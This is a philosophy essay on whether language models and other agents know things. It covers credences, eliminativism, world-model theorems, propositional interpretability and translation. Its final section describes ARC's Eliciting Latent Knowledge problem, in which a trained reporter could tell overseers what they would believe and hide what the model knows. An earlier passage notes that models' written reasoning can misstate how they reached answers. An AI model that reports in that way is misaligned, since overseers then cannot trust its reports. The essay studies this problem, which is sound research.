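1. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. People can observe this, just as they can with each other.
2. Nobody can answer a question without also having many other mental states, such as beliefs and intentions.
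3. ChatGPT therefore has those states as well, and is a complete cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to move from "it predicts text" to "it *just* predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is made of linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. A sceptic could add that text prediction explains everything the system does, but she would then have to show that this rules out understanding and answering, or else assume from the start that the system does neither. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise object that people who say "just" rarely specify which ability is missing. The second fallacy is to treat mistakes as proof that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

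The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had urged more caution in *Talking about Large Language Models*, which he first circulated in 2022. He argued that someone who asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon is in effect asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them using evidence from the world.

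Cappelen and Dever consider this requirement as one form of the objection that models have no bodies. Another is that models have no causal connection with the world. This second form is easier to answer, because the world affects the people who write about it, and their writing affects the model. Shanahan's requirement was a stronger objection in 2022 than it is now. He was discussing bare models, and many systems in use by 2026 can look things up, run a test and change their answer. His argument still applies to a model that can't do these things. But it would also apply to a prisoner whose only source of news was a pile of old newspapers, and the prisoner could know a lot from them.

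A related objection is that a system trained on text only connects words with other words, like someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. Cappelen and Dever deny that models face this "grounding" problem. Millière and Buckner describe one defence of that view, based on Kripke's theory of names. A schoolgirl who knows only that Cicero was some Roman can still talk about Cicero, because she got the name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit words from people in the same way. Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as others do. It is unclear whether models have such intentions, though some philosophers now doubt that they are needed.

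Some sceptics also say that a model cannot know anything because it has no justification. Cappelen and Dever reply that models have evidence for their beliefs. This is plausible when the evidence is a document in the prompt, which the model can read and cite. With facts from its training, a model is more like a person who remembers that broccoli is healthy but not where she read it. An internalist who accepts that she knows this needs a good reason to deny that the model knows such facts.

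The first step is the weakest. People also saw understanding in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, so ordinary observation can be badly wrong. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT has no intentions can also use the link between mental states in reverse, to conclude that it does not really answer questions. The experiments make Cappelen and Dever's case much stronger, because ELIZA could not have passed Smolin and Wilder's tests and had no beliefs about cakes that it could apply to ovens and bakery budgets.

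### Who knew the theorem

The accounts also disagree about cases in which a model proves a theorem and people check the proof. For example, a language model might discover a faster method for working out the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, and write a correct proof that the method always works. Three mathematicians might then verify the proof, simplify it and publish it under their own names.

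Suppose the model finished its proof on a Monday and the three authors finished checking it that Friday. Did anyone know on Tuesday that the method works?

According to reliabilism, whether the model knew on Monday depends on how it produces proofs. If nine out of ten of its confident proofs of hard theorems contained fatal errors, it did not know, even though this proof was correct. It did know if it had a dependable way of finding its own errors and believed the result. The authors' work on Friday gave them knowledge and gave everyone else evidence about the model, but it could not change whether the model knew before then.

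Observers who define knowledge by behaviour could say that the model knew on Monday if it could answer objections to the result, apply the method to a new network and explain which steps were essential. Paul's concept of instrumental knowledge would also allow this if the model succeeded reliably.

Checking matters more on Brandom's and Craig's accounts. A proof consists of reasons, so the model did much of what Brandom asks of a knower, but the authors, not the model, put their names to the claim and would have to withdraw it if someone found a mistake. On Craig's account, the model may have been right on Tuesday, but nobody could yet recognise it as a good informant on this question. If such proofs almost always survived checking, mathematicians might start to trust them without reading them, as engineers trust a calculator.

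Goddu and colleagues would say that only the authors ever knew, because the model is a tool. This is harder to accept here than for a map of Oxford, which records what surveyors had already found out. Nobody had found this proof before the model did.

Accounts based on information do worst. A theorem could not have been false, so Dretske's definition does not apply to it. Halpern and Moses's basic definition implies that every person and every object had always known the theorem. Their algorithmic version gives a more sensible answer, since it requires a procedure that can reach the result. Popper can say that the proof was objective knowledge from the moment it existed, whether or not anyone understood it.

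It may also be wrong to say that the model as a whole knew the theorem. The proof came from particular sessions, and another session on the Wednesday might not have found it again. At most, the sessions that produced the proof knew the theorem, along with any later ones that could read their notes. The reliabilist answer seems best overall, because it explains why a correct but lucky proof would not have been enough for knowledge, and it doesn't make the model's knowledge depend on what other people did later in the week.

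| Account | Can today's language models know facts? | Who knew the theorem first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably produced true belief (Kornblith) | Yes, where they have beliefs from a reliable process | The model on Monday, if its process was reliable |
| Information (Dretske; Halpern and Moses) | Possibly, including facts they never state | Dretske: no verdict; Halpern and Moses's basic definition: everyone, always |
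| Pattern in behaviour (McCarthy, Newell, Dennett) | Yes, if this helps to predict what they do | The model on Monday, if it could use the result |
| Reasons and commitment (Brandom) | Doubtful, since other people answer for what they say | The authors on Friday |
| Good informants (Craig) | Yes, on subjects where people can tell that they are reliable | The authors on Friday, unless people could already trust the model |
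| Living agents (Goddu and colleagues) | No | The authors on Friday |
| Knowledge without a knower (Popper) | Their texts can contain knowledge | Nobody had to know it, since the proof contained it on Monday |

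## Systems that might be better described without knowledge

Whether the model knew its theorem on the Monday depends on which account of knowledge is right. But an engineer might have nothing left to explain once she had described the model's confidence in each step, its goal and how its calculations ran. "Knowledge" would then be a poor tool for describing the system, even if some definition of it fit.

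### Confidence in place of knowledge

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes an agent by its credences and by its utilities, which are numbers for how much it wants each outcome. An ideal agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Suppose a woman is 0.8 confident that a shop is open. Finding it open is worth 10 to her and the walk costs 3. Going has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, and staying at home has 0, so she goes. The calculation never asks whether she knows that the shop is open.

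Jeffrey (2016), in *Probable knowledge*, a reprint of a 1968 paper, proposed using the concept of belief where philosophers had used "the grander concept" of knowledge. Learning is an obvious difficulty for this proposal. On the usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes, an agent that learns E changes its credence in S to its earlier credence in S given E. This makes the agent certain of E, which looks very much like coming to know it.

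Richard Jeffrey answered with a rule for learning without certainty. In his example, a man looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but it might be blue or, just possibly, violet.

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that it will sell tomorrow, if it is this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

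To get his new credence that the cloth will sell, he multiplies each number in the last column by his new credence in that colour and adds the results. That credence falls from 0.56 to 0.42. He has learned something useful without becoming certain of any colour. The rule works only if the glance leaves the last column unchanged, a condition that *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls "Rigidity".

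Papineau (2019) goes further in *The disvalue of knowledge* and calls the concept of knowledge "a relic of a bygone age" that does harm, for instance in criminal courts. A standard case in legal philosophy illustrates his concern. A camera films 99 of 100 prisoners attacking a guard while one stands aside, but nobody can identify them. The chance that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, yet most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence, apparently because nobody knows that he did it. The same court might convict on the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, and so convict more innocent people.

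David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher have defended the courts' reluctance to convict on statistics alone by appealing to incentives. If judges did convict on such evidence, a prisoner would be convicted whatever he did, so the law would give him no reason to stay out of the crime. This is a good defence of the courts, and Papineau could accept it because it makes no use of knowledge.

Williamson's deeper objection is that an agent needs evidence to update its credences, and that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. Suppose a woman has watched fifty red balls come out of a bag and is nearly certain that the next will be red too. She is right, but she can't count that as evidence until she sees the ball. On Williamson's view, this is because she doesn't know it yet. If he is right, the theory that was supposed to replace knowledge already depends on it.

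Jeffrey can reply that the man with the cloth updates on a shift in his credences, not on a proposition he knows. But Jeffrey's rule takes the new figure of 0.70 as given. It treats a man with good eyesight the same as a man who picked 0.70 on a whim, and we want to say that only the first has learned anything about the cloth. Williamson is therefore right that credences leave something out. It is less clear that what is missing must be knowledge, since a reliabilist could say only that the good observer's figures tend to be accurate.

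In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that credences can themselves be knowledge. A forecaster whose records make her 0.7 confident of rain may know that rain is more likely than not, but someone who got the same figure from a horoscope does not. On this view, an agent described by its credences may still have knowledge, though the description doesn't settle which credences qualify.

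Limited minds also have a practical reason to use something simpler than credences. An agent that tracked every way 30 yes-or-no facts could combine would need 2³⁰ − 1 probabilities, which is over a billion. Programs reduce the number by assuming that many facts are independent of each other, and people reduce it by treating most things as settled. The woman going to the shop does not assign a probability to the shop still being on the same street. Any agent with a finite memory will probably need some such shorthand. But treating a matter as settled is closer to believing than to knowing, because an agent can treat a falsehood as settled.

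### Churchland's case against belief

Jeffrey kept belief and made it a matter of degree. Paul Churchland wanted to get rid of belief as well. He argued against folk psychology, which Lycan describes as the common-sense generalisations about the mind that almost everyone accepts. One is that if a person wants something and believes that a certain act will get it, she will try that act unless she has a better plan or a competing desire.

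Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires form a bad theory. In his view, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone catches a ball, has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and connects poorly with the sciences of the brain. Chemists once explained burning by the escape of phlogiston, and later concluded that phlogiston does not exist. Churchland expected neuroscientists to conclude the same about beliefs. If beliefs do not exist, then on any account of knowledge that requires belief, neither people nor anything else can have knowledge.

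Critics often reply that the view defeats itself, since Churchland apparently believes that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers with an imagined case from an earlier century, in which someone denies that living things contain a "vital spirit" and his opponents object that without it he would be dead and his words meaningless. The objection assumes the theory in dispute. Churchland thinks his critics do the same when they insist that a meaningful assertion must express a belief.

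Folk psychology's successes are harder for him to explain. Jerry Fodor pointed out that a stranger can phone to invite him to lecture, and after that short call both of them will turn up at the same airport weeks later. No neuroscientist could have predicted this from their brains. Few false theories work so well across so many situations, though some, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, have made good predictions.

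Even a largely false theory can be about something real. People once thought that the stars were lights fixed to a rotating sphere, and the stars were real even though nearly everything people believed about them was false. The theory of reference that Kornblith uses for "knowledge" allows "belief" to refer to something real in the same way, even if our theory of belief is largely false. Churchland's argument is a good reason to expect science to revise our ideas about belief, but a much weaker reason to conclude that there are no beliefs.

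His argument has more force for machines and aliens. People developed folk psychology by dealing with other people, and its success with them is poor evidence that it will fit a mind that works quite differently. In 1990, for example, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. It stored all of them in the same set of connection strengths. A network trained on a seventeenth statement as well had different connection strengths throughout. Nobody could point to the part that held the fact about dogs, or say that this fact and not another had produced a given answer. Folk psychology seems to assume that one belief can be separated from another, as when we say that a man took his umbrella because he thought it would rain and not because he thought it looked smart.

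This counts against belief only if a belief has to be a separate record. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* proposes that to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, which requires no such record. Dennett's account doesn't require one either. If these accounts are right, whether a system has beliefs depends on what it can do with its information.

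### A robot that finds food without a map

A hypothetical robot moves through a small maze of squares, one of which contains food. From the starting square, the food is three steps away by the upward route, five by the left route and seven by the right route. The upward and left routes share their last step, while the right route reaches the food from the other side. Food is worth 10 points and each attempted step loses 1 point, so the routes score 7, 5 and 3. The robot can't turn round on the way. A trip ends when the robot reaches the food, a barrier, or the usual food square when that square is empty. Someone then carries the robot back to the start.

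Two programs could run this robot, a value learner and a map learner. For each move it can make in each square, the value learner stores the number of points it got from that move onward the last time it made it. It always makes the move with the highest number. The map learner stores which squares connect and where the food is, and works out the scores when it needs them. While nothing changes, both go up every time, and no one could tell them apart just by watching.

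Now put a barrier across the last step that the upward and left-hand routes share.

| | Up | Left | Right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner at the start | 7 | 5 | 3 | Up |
| Value learner after one failed trip | −3 | 5 | 3 | Left |
| Value learner after two failed trips | −3 | −5 | 3 | Right |
| Map learner at the start | 7 | 5 | 3 | Up |
| Map learner after one failed trip | No route | No route | 3 | Right |

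Both robots hit the same barrier on their first trip. The map learner removes one connection from its map, which rules out the left-hand route too. The value learner cannot infer this and has to fail again to learn it.

The robots' behavior differs even more when the food moves. Suppose we remove the barrier, put the food two steps to the right of the start, carry each robot there so that its sensors detect the food, and then return it to the start. The map learner changes one entry, calculates that going right now scores 8, and goes right. The value learner has not made a move itself, so its numbers are still 7, 5 and 3. It tries up first, then left, and finds the food only on its third trip.

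It is natural to say that the map learner knows where the food is, but the value learner is a harder case. Before the food moved, someone who read the value learner's whole table could have located the food, because the highest numbers, the 9s, belonged to the moves that led straight into the food square. The robot therefore had the information, but it could use it only to choose its next move towards food. If it needed water, its table would not help it reach a tap it had passed many times, whereas the map learner could plan a route to the tap with the map it already had. Starzak and Newen require a belief to combine with different desires, and by their standard the value learner has no belief about where the food is. Its ability is closer to Ryle's knowing how, since it can get to the food as long as the food does not move.

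Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it. The value learner is at most such a case. An engineer would predict its behavior better from the table of numbers than from any sentence about what it knows.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze with this layout in 1930. After meeting the barrier, most rats skipped the second route and took the third, as the map learner does. Some much more impressive systems resemble the value learner instead. In 2015, DeepMind described a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games with a network that estimated only how good each move was. A system can therefore do at least one thing very well without anything like a list of facts.

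### Colonies and slime moulds

In other systems it is unclear what the knower would be. Argentine ants lay scent as they walk and tend to follow the stronger trail. In the 1980s, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues connected a nest to food by a bridge with a short branch and a long one. Ants that happened to take the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up there faster, and soon nearly all the ants were using it. Experiments of this kind fit a simple formula. If S ants have marked the short branch and L the long one, the chance that the next ant takes the short one is about

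(20 + S)² / [(20 + S)² + (20 + L)²].

With 40 marks on the short branch and 10 on the long one, this is 60² / (60² + 30²) = 0.8.

None of these ants has compared the two branches, so if anything knows which is shorter, it is the colony. But the record is in the scent on the bridge, which rain could wash away without changing the ants. One could count the trails as part of the knower, though it would be odd for a knower to include scent on a bridge.

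The slime mould *Physarum* raises the same problem with a single organism. It is one large cell with no nerves. It leaves slime behind as it crawls and avoids places where it finds slime, so its memory of where it has been is outside its body. Chris Reid and colleagues reported in 2012 that when they put food behind a U-shaped trap, nearly all the moulds got round the trap on a clean surface, but only about a third did when the surface was already covered in slime, which hid their own trails.

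A system made of many parts can still have knowledge. A woman can know that Turin is in Italy even though no nerve cell in her brain knows it. A better reason to doubt that the colony has knowledge is that, like the value learner, it does only one thing with its information. When the researchers added the short branch after the ants had settled on the long one, most of the ants kept to the long one. It is more accurate to say that the colony has settled on a branch than that it knows which branch is shorter, because "knows" would lead us to expect an ability to correct itself that the colony doesn't have.

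### Whether a good controller must be a model

All these systems do well at a narrow task. Many researchers have suspected that a system can't do well at much more than this without some internal counterpart of the world, and some theorems seem to support them.

The good regulator theorem comes from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps something within limits, as a thermostat does. If the title were right, even a thermostat would have to be a model of the room.

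Conant and Ashby proved much less than that. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that their proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. It shows that such a regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and Conant and Ashby took this pattern of responses to be the model. But by that definition, a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens also has a model. A heavy lid that keeps rain out of a barrel would count, though it doesn't model the weather in any useful sense.

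Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer first decides which combined states of the agent and its surroundings count as good. She then picks a set R of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it is in one of them. When the agent is in state x, she credits it with believing that its surroundings are in one of the states that R pairs with x:

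ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and its heating is off only when the room is above 20. An observer can then say that, when the heating is off, the thermostat believes the room is between 20 and 25 degrees. Virgo and colleagues show that beliefs assigned this way always change sensibly, in that after each action and sensor reading, the agent still allows for every possibility that a careful reasoner would have to consider.

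By this definition, a doorstop also has a model. It has only one state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change as she eliminates suspects. They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, which makes their theorem a precise version of part of Dennett's intentional stance. The theorem guarantees that a successful regulator can be described in terms of beliefs, but not that the description will be useful.

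### What an agent with many goals must contain

A stronger result concerns agents that can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can work out from its choices how its world behaves. They assume that

- the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other,
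- the rules of the world stay the same,
- the agent always sees which state the world is in, and
- the agent accepts any goal made up of up to n steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.

They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

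The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an investigator wants to find this figure by watching a robot. She tells the robot to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it achieves its goal if the door opens at most r times, and if it pressed blue, it achieves its goal if the door opens more than r times. A perfect agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of success.

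| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The robot switches to red at r = 7, which tells the investigator that the door opens on roughly seven pushes out of ten. She can repeat this for every state and action until she has a complete predictive model. If P is the true chance that an action leads to a certain state, her estimate is off by at most

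√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P = 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 when it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent's choices must therefore contain a more accurate model if it can carry out longer plans.

The value learner in the maze is not a counterexample to this result, because it has only one goal. To meet the assumptions, it would need tables of numbers for a huge range of goals, and an investigator could then recover the map from its choices. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work, so an investigator cannot learn anything about the probabilities from its choices.

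No real agent is competent at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that acts only on the current state will do arbitrarily badly at some sufficiently long goal. They therefore apply the argument to one part of the world at a time. An agent that does well on goals involving the sticky door must have an accurate model of the door, but it may be completely wrong about parts of the world that its tasks don't depend on. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from them were fairly accurate on average.

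Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about perception and chance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, and allows it to act partly at random and see only part of the world. Such an agent must remember enough to distinguish situations that call for different bets. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that an agent that can't see everything may achieve a goal without realising it. If its goals concern only what it observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

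The recovered model also leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose it gives the door a 70% chance of opening after a push and a 50% chance after a kick. Those probabilities are enough to choose between pushing and kicking, but not to determine whether a kick would have worked on an occasion when a push failed. Nayebi proves that even an exact model of this kind does not in general answer such questions.

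Richens and colleagues draw no conclusions about what a capable agent knows. Their theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The model is a long list of probabilities, and the proof does not require the agent to store "the door sticks" as a separate fact that it could state or combine with other facts. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, researchers use the term "world model" in many senses, and this is one of the less demanding ones.

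Still, the model resembles knowledge in one important way, which is that it has to be accurate. Some older theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be wildly wrong. Here the recovered probabilities have to be close to the true ones. The model is also much more significant than the information in Flint's orbiting rock, because the agent's success depends on it. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a widely capable mind needs something that serves many of the same functions as knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect that a list of known facts will be the best way to describe such a mind.

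### Whether to interpret machines through propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we should still describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true, wanting it to be true, or being 80% confident that it is. He proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system, which would keep a running list of a machine's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

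His main argument is that less informative descriptions miss what people most need to find out. Researchers may discover that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, but this fits a plan to kill humans as well as a rule against killing them. Finding the whole proposition is not enough either. A system that processes loan applications might represent that lenders often reject people from a certain group, and it matters a great deal whether the system believes this or is trying to bring it about.

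In response to Churchland's challenge, Chalmers accepts that belief and desire are crude categories and that researchers may replace them with better ones. He therefore writes of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind or anything like a sentence. A mouse's internal map can qualify, and so can a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees. This broad definition avoids many disputes about whether machines have minds, but it also means that almost any system with a goal will have attitudes. The value learner would get a log too, with entries about how good each move is but none about where the food is.

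Present methods fall well short of a thought log. In one experiment Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Another method breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the study Chalmers discusses, just under half of the features seemed interpretable. Many of these may correspond to concepts, but researchers still need to find out how the model combines concepts into propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it is often inaccurate about how the model reached its answer.

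The propositional description fits some systems almost literally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories of belief imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires. These agents are programs built around a language model that store their plans and observations as English sentences and consult them before acting. If an agent goes elsewhere because it has stored the sentence "the shop is closed", an engineer who refused to mention what the agent believes would lose the best available explanation of its behavior.

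Chalmers thinks that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a description of its propositional attitudes, but that the attitudes give the system's reasons and are easier for people to understand. This position is sensible, and the robots in the maze support it. The value learner is better described by its table of numbers, but "it thinks the food is at the top" is a good short description of the map learner.

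Even a perfect thought log would not be enough to establish what a system knows. Beliefs and credences can be wrong, so someone would have to compare the entries with the world and check how the system arrived at them. This is worth doing when people need to decide whether to rely on the system, but often unnecessary when they only want to predict what it will do next. Some entries may also be hard to write down. Chalmers thinks researchers should be open to propositions that our language can't express, and may need new notation to capture them as well as possible.

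## Minds whose concepts do not match ours

A list of a machine's beliefs is useful only if people can understand it. A mind might represent its surroundings accurately and still divide them up differently from us, with no category that matches "chair" or "diamond". We would then struggle to say what that mind knows, because we have to describe it in our own words. Philosophers discussed this for decades as a problem about translation, and AI researchers later faced the same problem when they tried to question machines.

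### Translating an unknown language

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied, a situation he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "there's a rabbit" and asks "Gavagai?" whenever an animal appears. The speaker agrees when it is a rabbit and disagrees when it is an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the same answers would also support the translation "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of one.

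The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would show that the word means the whole rabbit only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly, and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor defended more elaborate tests of this kind. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that an odd enough translation can fit the results of any such test.

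Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never settles a scientific theory either, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that even after we choose a complete theory of the physical world, rival translations still fit everything in it. His argument depends on his view that only a speaker's observable behaviour can determine what their words mean. Anyone who thinks the speaker's brain also matters can reject his conclusion.

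The rabbit example gives little reason to doubt that the speaker has knowledge. On either translation he is reliably right about when rabbits are near, so he knows something, and the linguists disagree only about how to state what he knows. Quine's broader argument would raise a more serious problem. He thought that two translations of a person's whole theory of the world could fit all his behaviour even if the same sentence came out true in one and false in the other. Since nobody can know a falsehood, whether the speaker had knowledge would then depend on the translation. But Quine supported this with general considerations and gave no worked case like the rabbit.

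### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Many writers have said that distant cultures or periods have their own "conceptual schemes", which outsiders may be unable to translate. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of this idea. He took a scheme to be a language, or a group of languages that people can translate into one another, and asked what would make something a scheme if we could not translate it at all.

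On one view, a conceptual scheme organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and a language that sorts shoes and shirts must have ways of talking about them, which we could translate. On another view, a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He denied that we understand truth well enough apart from translation to make sense of this. Our best grasp of truth comes from sentences like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", each of which translates the sentence it is about.

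Partial failures of translation are easier to understand. Suppose your friend sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, and says "Look at that handsome yawl". He may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, but if he has a good view of it, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. You can judge this only because you assume that most of his beliefs are true, which philosophers call charity. Davidson added that we need not say whether such a difference lies in someone's concepts or in his beliefs.

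If Davidson is right, we could state much of what any speaker knows, because we could not interpret a speaker who shared few of our beliefs. (He doubted that creatures without language have beliefs at all.) Thomas Nagel's counterexample is a community of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk to each other but could never understand general relativity. If a philosopher among them used Davidson's argument to deny that there could be truths beyond their grasp, the philosopher would be wrong, and we might be in the same position relative to some other species.

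The failure would be only partial, as Davidson could reply, because the nine-year-olds would understand much of what adults say about bread and the weather. But even a partial failure is a problem, because the children could see that physicists knew a great deal without being able to say what the physicists knew.

### Languages and sciences unlike ours

Matti Eklund thinks that a language could differ from ours in the kinds of meaning its expressions have. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund recalls a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no nouns. Its speakers report a moonrise over a river as "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund thinks even this language is fairly familiar, since it relies on verbs. According to Mahant's (2025) review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, a truly alien language might have expressions that relate to the world without referring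 to things or describing them. Eklund thinks such languages are possible mainly because it would be a miracle if ours included every kind of meaning.

This is a plausible argument that alien languages are possible, but it does not tell us how to recognise one. We can hear sounds and study grammar, but we cannot directly observe what a sentence represents. Mahant points out that beings could utter ordinary English sentences and mean something alien by them, and mentions Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that the outputs of AI systems may have contents of this kind. If so, a machine's fluent English would be weak evidence that it classifies things as we do.

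Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that we could still represent whatever aliens represent. If they use the word "flurg", we can stipulate that our new word "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had objected that, on a simple version of this idea, we would refer to the same thing without representing it in the same way. Richardson answers that we could also stipulate that "F" has the relevant structure of the alien word, though he admits that this may be impossible in practice. In his view, we might lack the ability to understand the word directly when we hear it, as we do with words in our own language.

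We can say that someone knows something without knowing it ourselves, and this applies to aliens too. Visitors to an alien planet could have good evidence that its engineers knew why their engines ran, if the engineers predicted faults and corrected one another's mistakes. So we can recognise that an alien has knowledge even if we can't translate it well enough to report it in full.

Carl Sagan and others expected aliens to share our physics and mathematics, because the same laws hold everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected this "one world, one science" argument. He held that science comes from an interaction between nature and particular inquirers, so different inquirers may produce different sciences of the same world. An alien science could differ from ours in how it states its results, which subjects it pursues and which concepts it uses. Intelligent creatures in a dark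 ocean under a moon's ice, for instance, might have an elaborate science of currents and no astronomy. Rescher thought we should presume that such a science is as far beyond our reach as the human science of the remote future. The physicist Daniel Whiteson similarly suggests in *Do aliens do physics?* (2026) that aliens might understand time and causality differently, or develop technology without theories to explain it.

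Rescher makes a good case that alien science would be different, but a weaker one that we could not understand it. A science of currents would add to ours without contradicting it, and we could test its predictions in the same water. Practical success would also give us something in common, since anyone who can land a probe on a comet must be able to predict the comet's path. This would not show that they had our concept of gravity, because the network trained on simulated planets predicted orbits almost perfectly without using Newton's law.

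### Asking a machine about a diamond

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, ran into the problem of translation while trying to find out what machines know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences produce a good video because a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system apparently has to know about the picture, and the problem is how to get it to report what it knows.

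Suppose engineers add a "reporter", a program that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* works out what the predictor takes to be happening and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

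They give different answers only when the video would fool people, and people cannot supply correct answers in those cases. If people sometimes make mistakes during training, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to favour the direct translator and looked for a case where each would fail. For example, engineers could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's, and as the predictor's model of the world grows, that connection may become more complicated than human reasoning, which stays the same size.

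Another proposal was to favour reporters that rely on early steps in the predictor's calculation, since the predictor presumably works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. But a thief might tamper perfectly with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. At that point people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the thief may still take it. A reporter that stopped as soon as it could tell what people would believe would answer early and might be wrong. For every proposal, Christiano and colleagues could imagine a case in which it failed.

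### What it means for the predictor to know

Christiano and colleagues say that people have to judge whether a machine really knew something, and they do not define "know". But they list signs that together strongly suggest that a machine knew the answer to a question. The question must be about something in the world whose effects people roughly understand, and the machine must understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the machine's computation must also vary reliably with the fact, and this correlation must help explain why the machine does well at its task, both in general and in the particular case.

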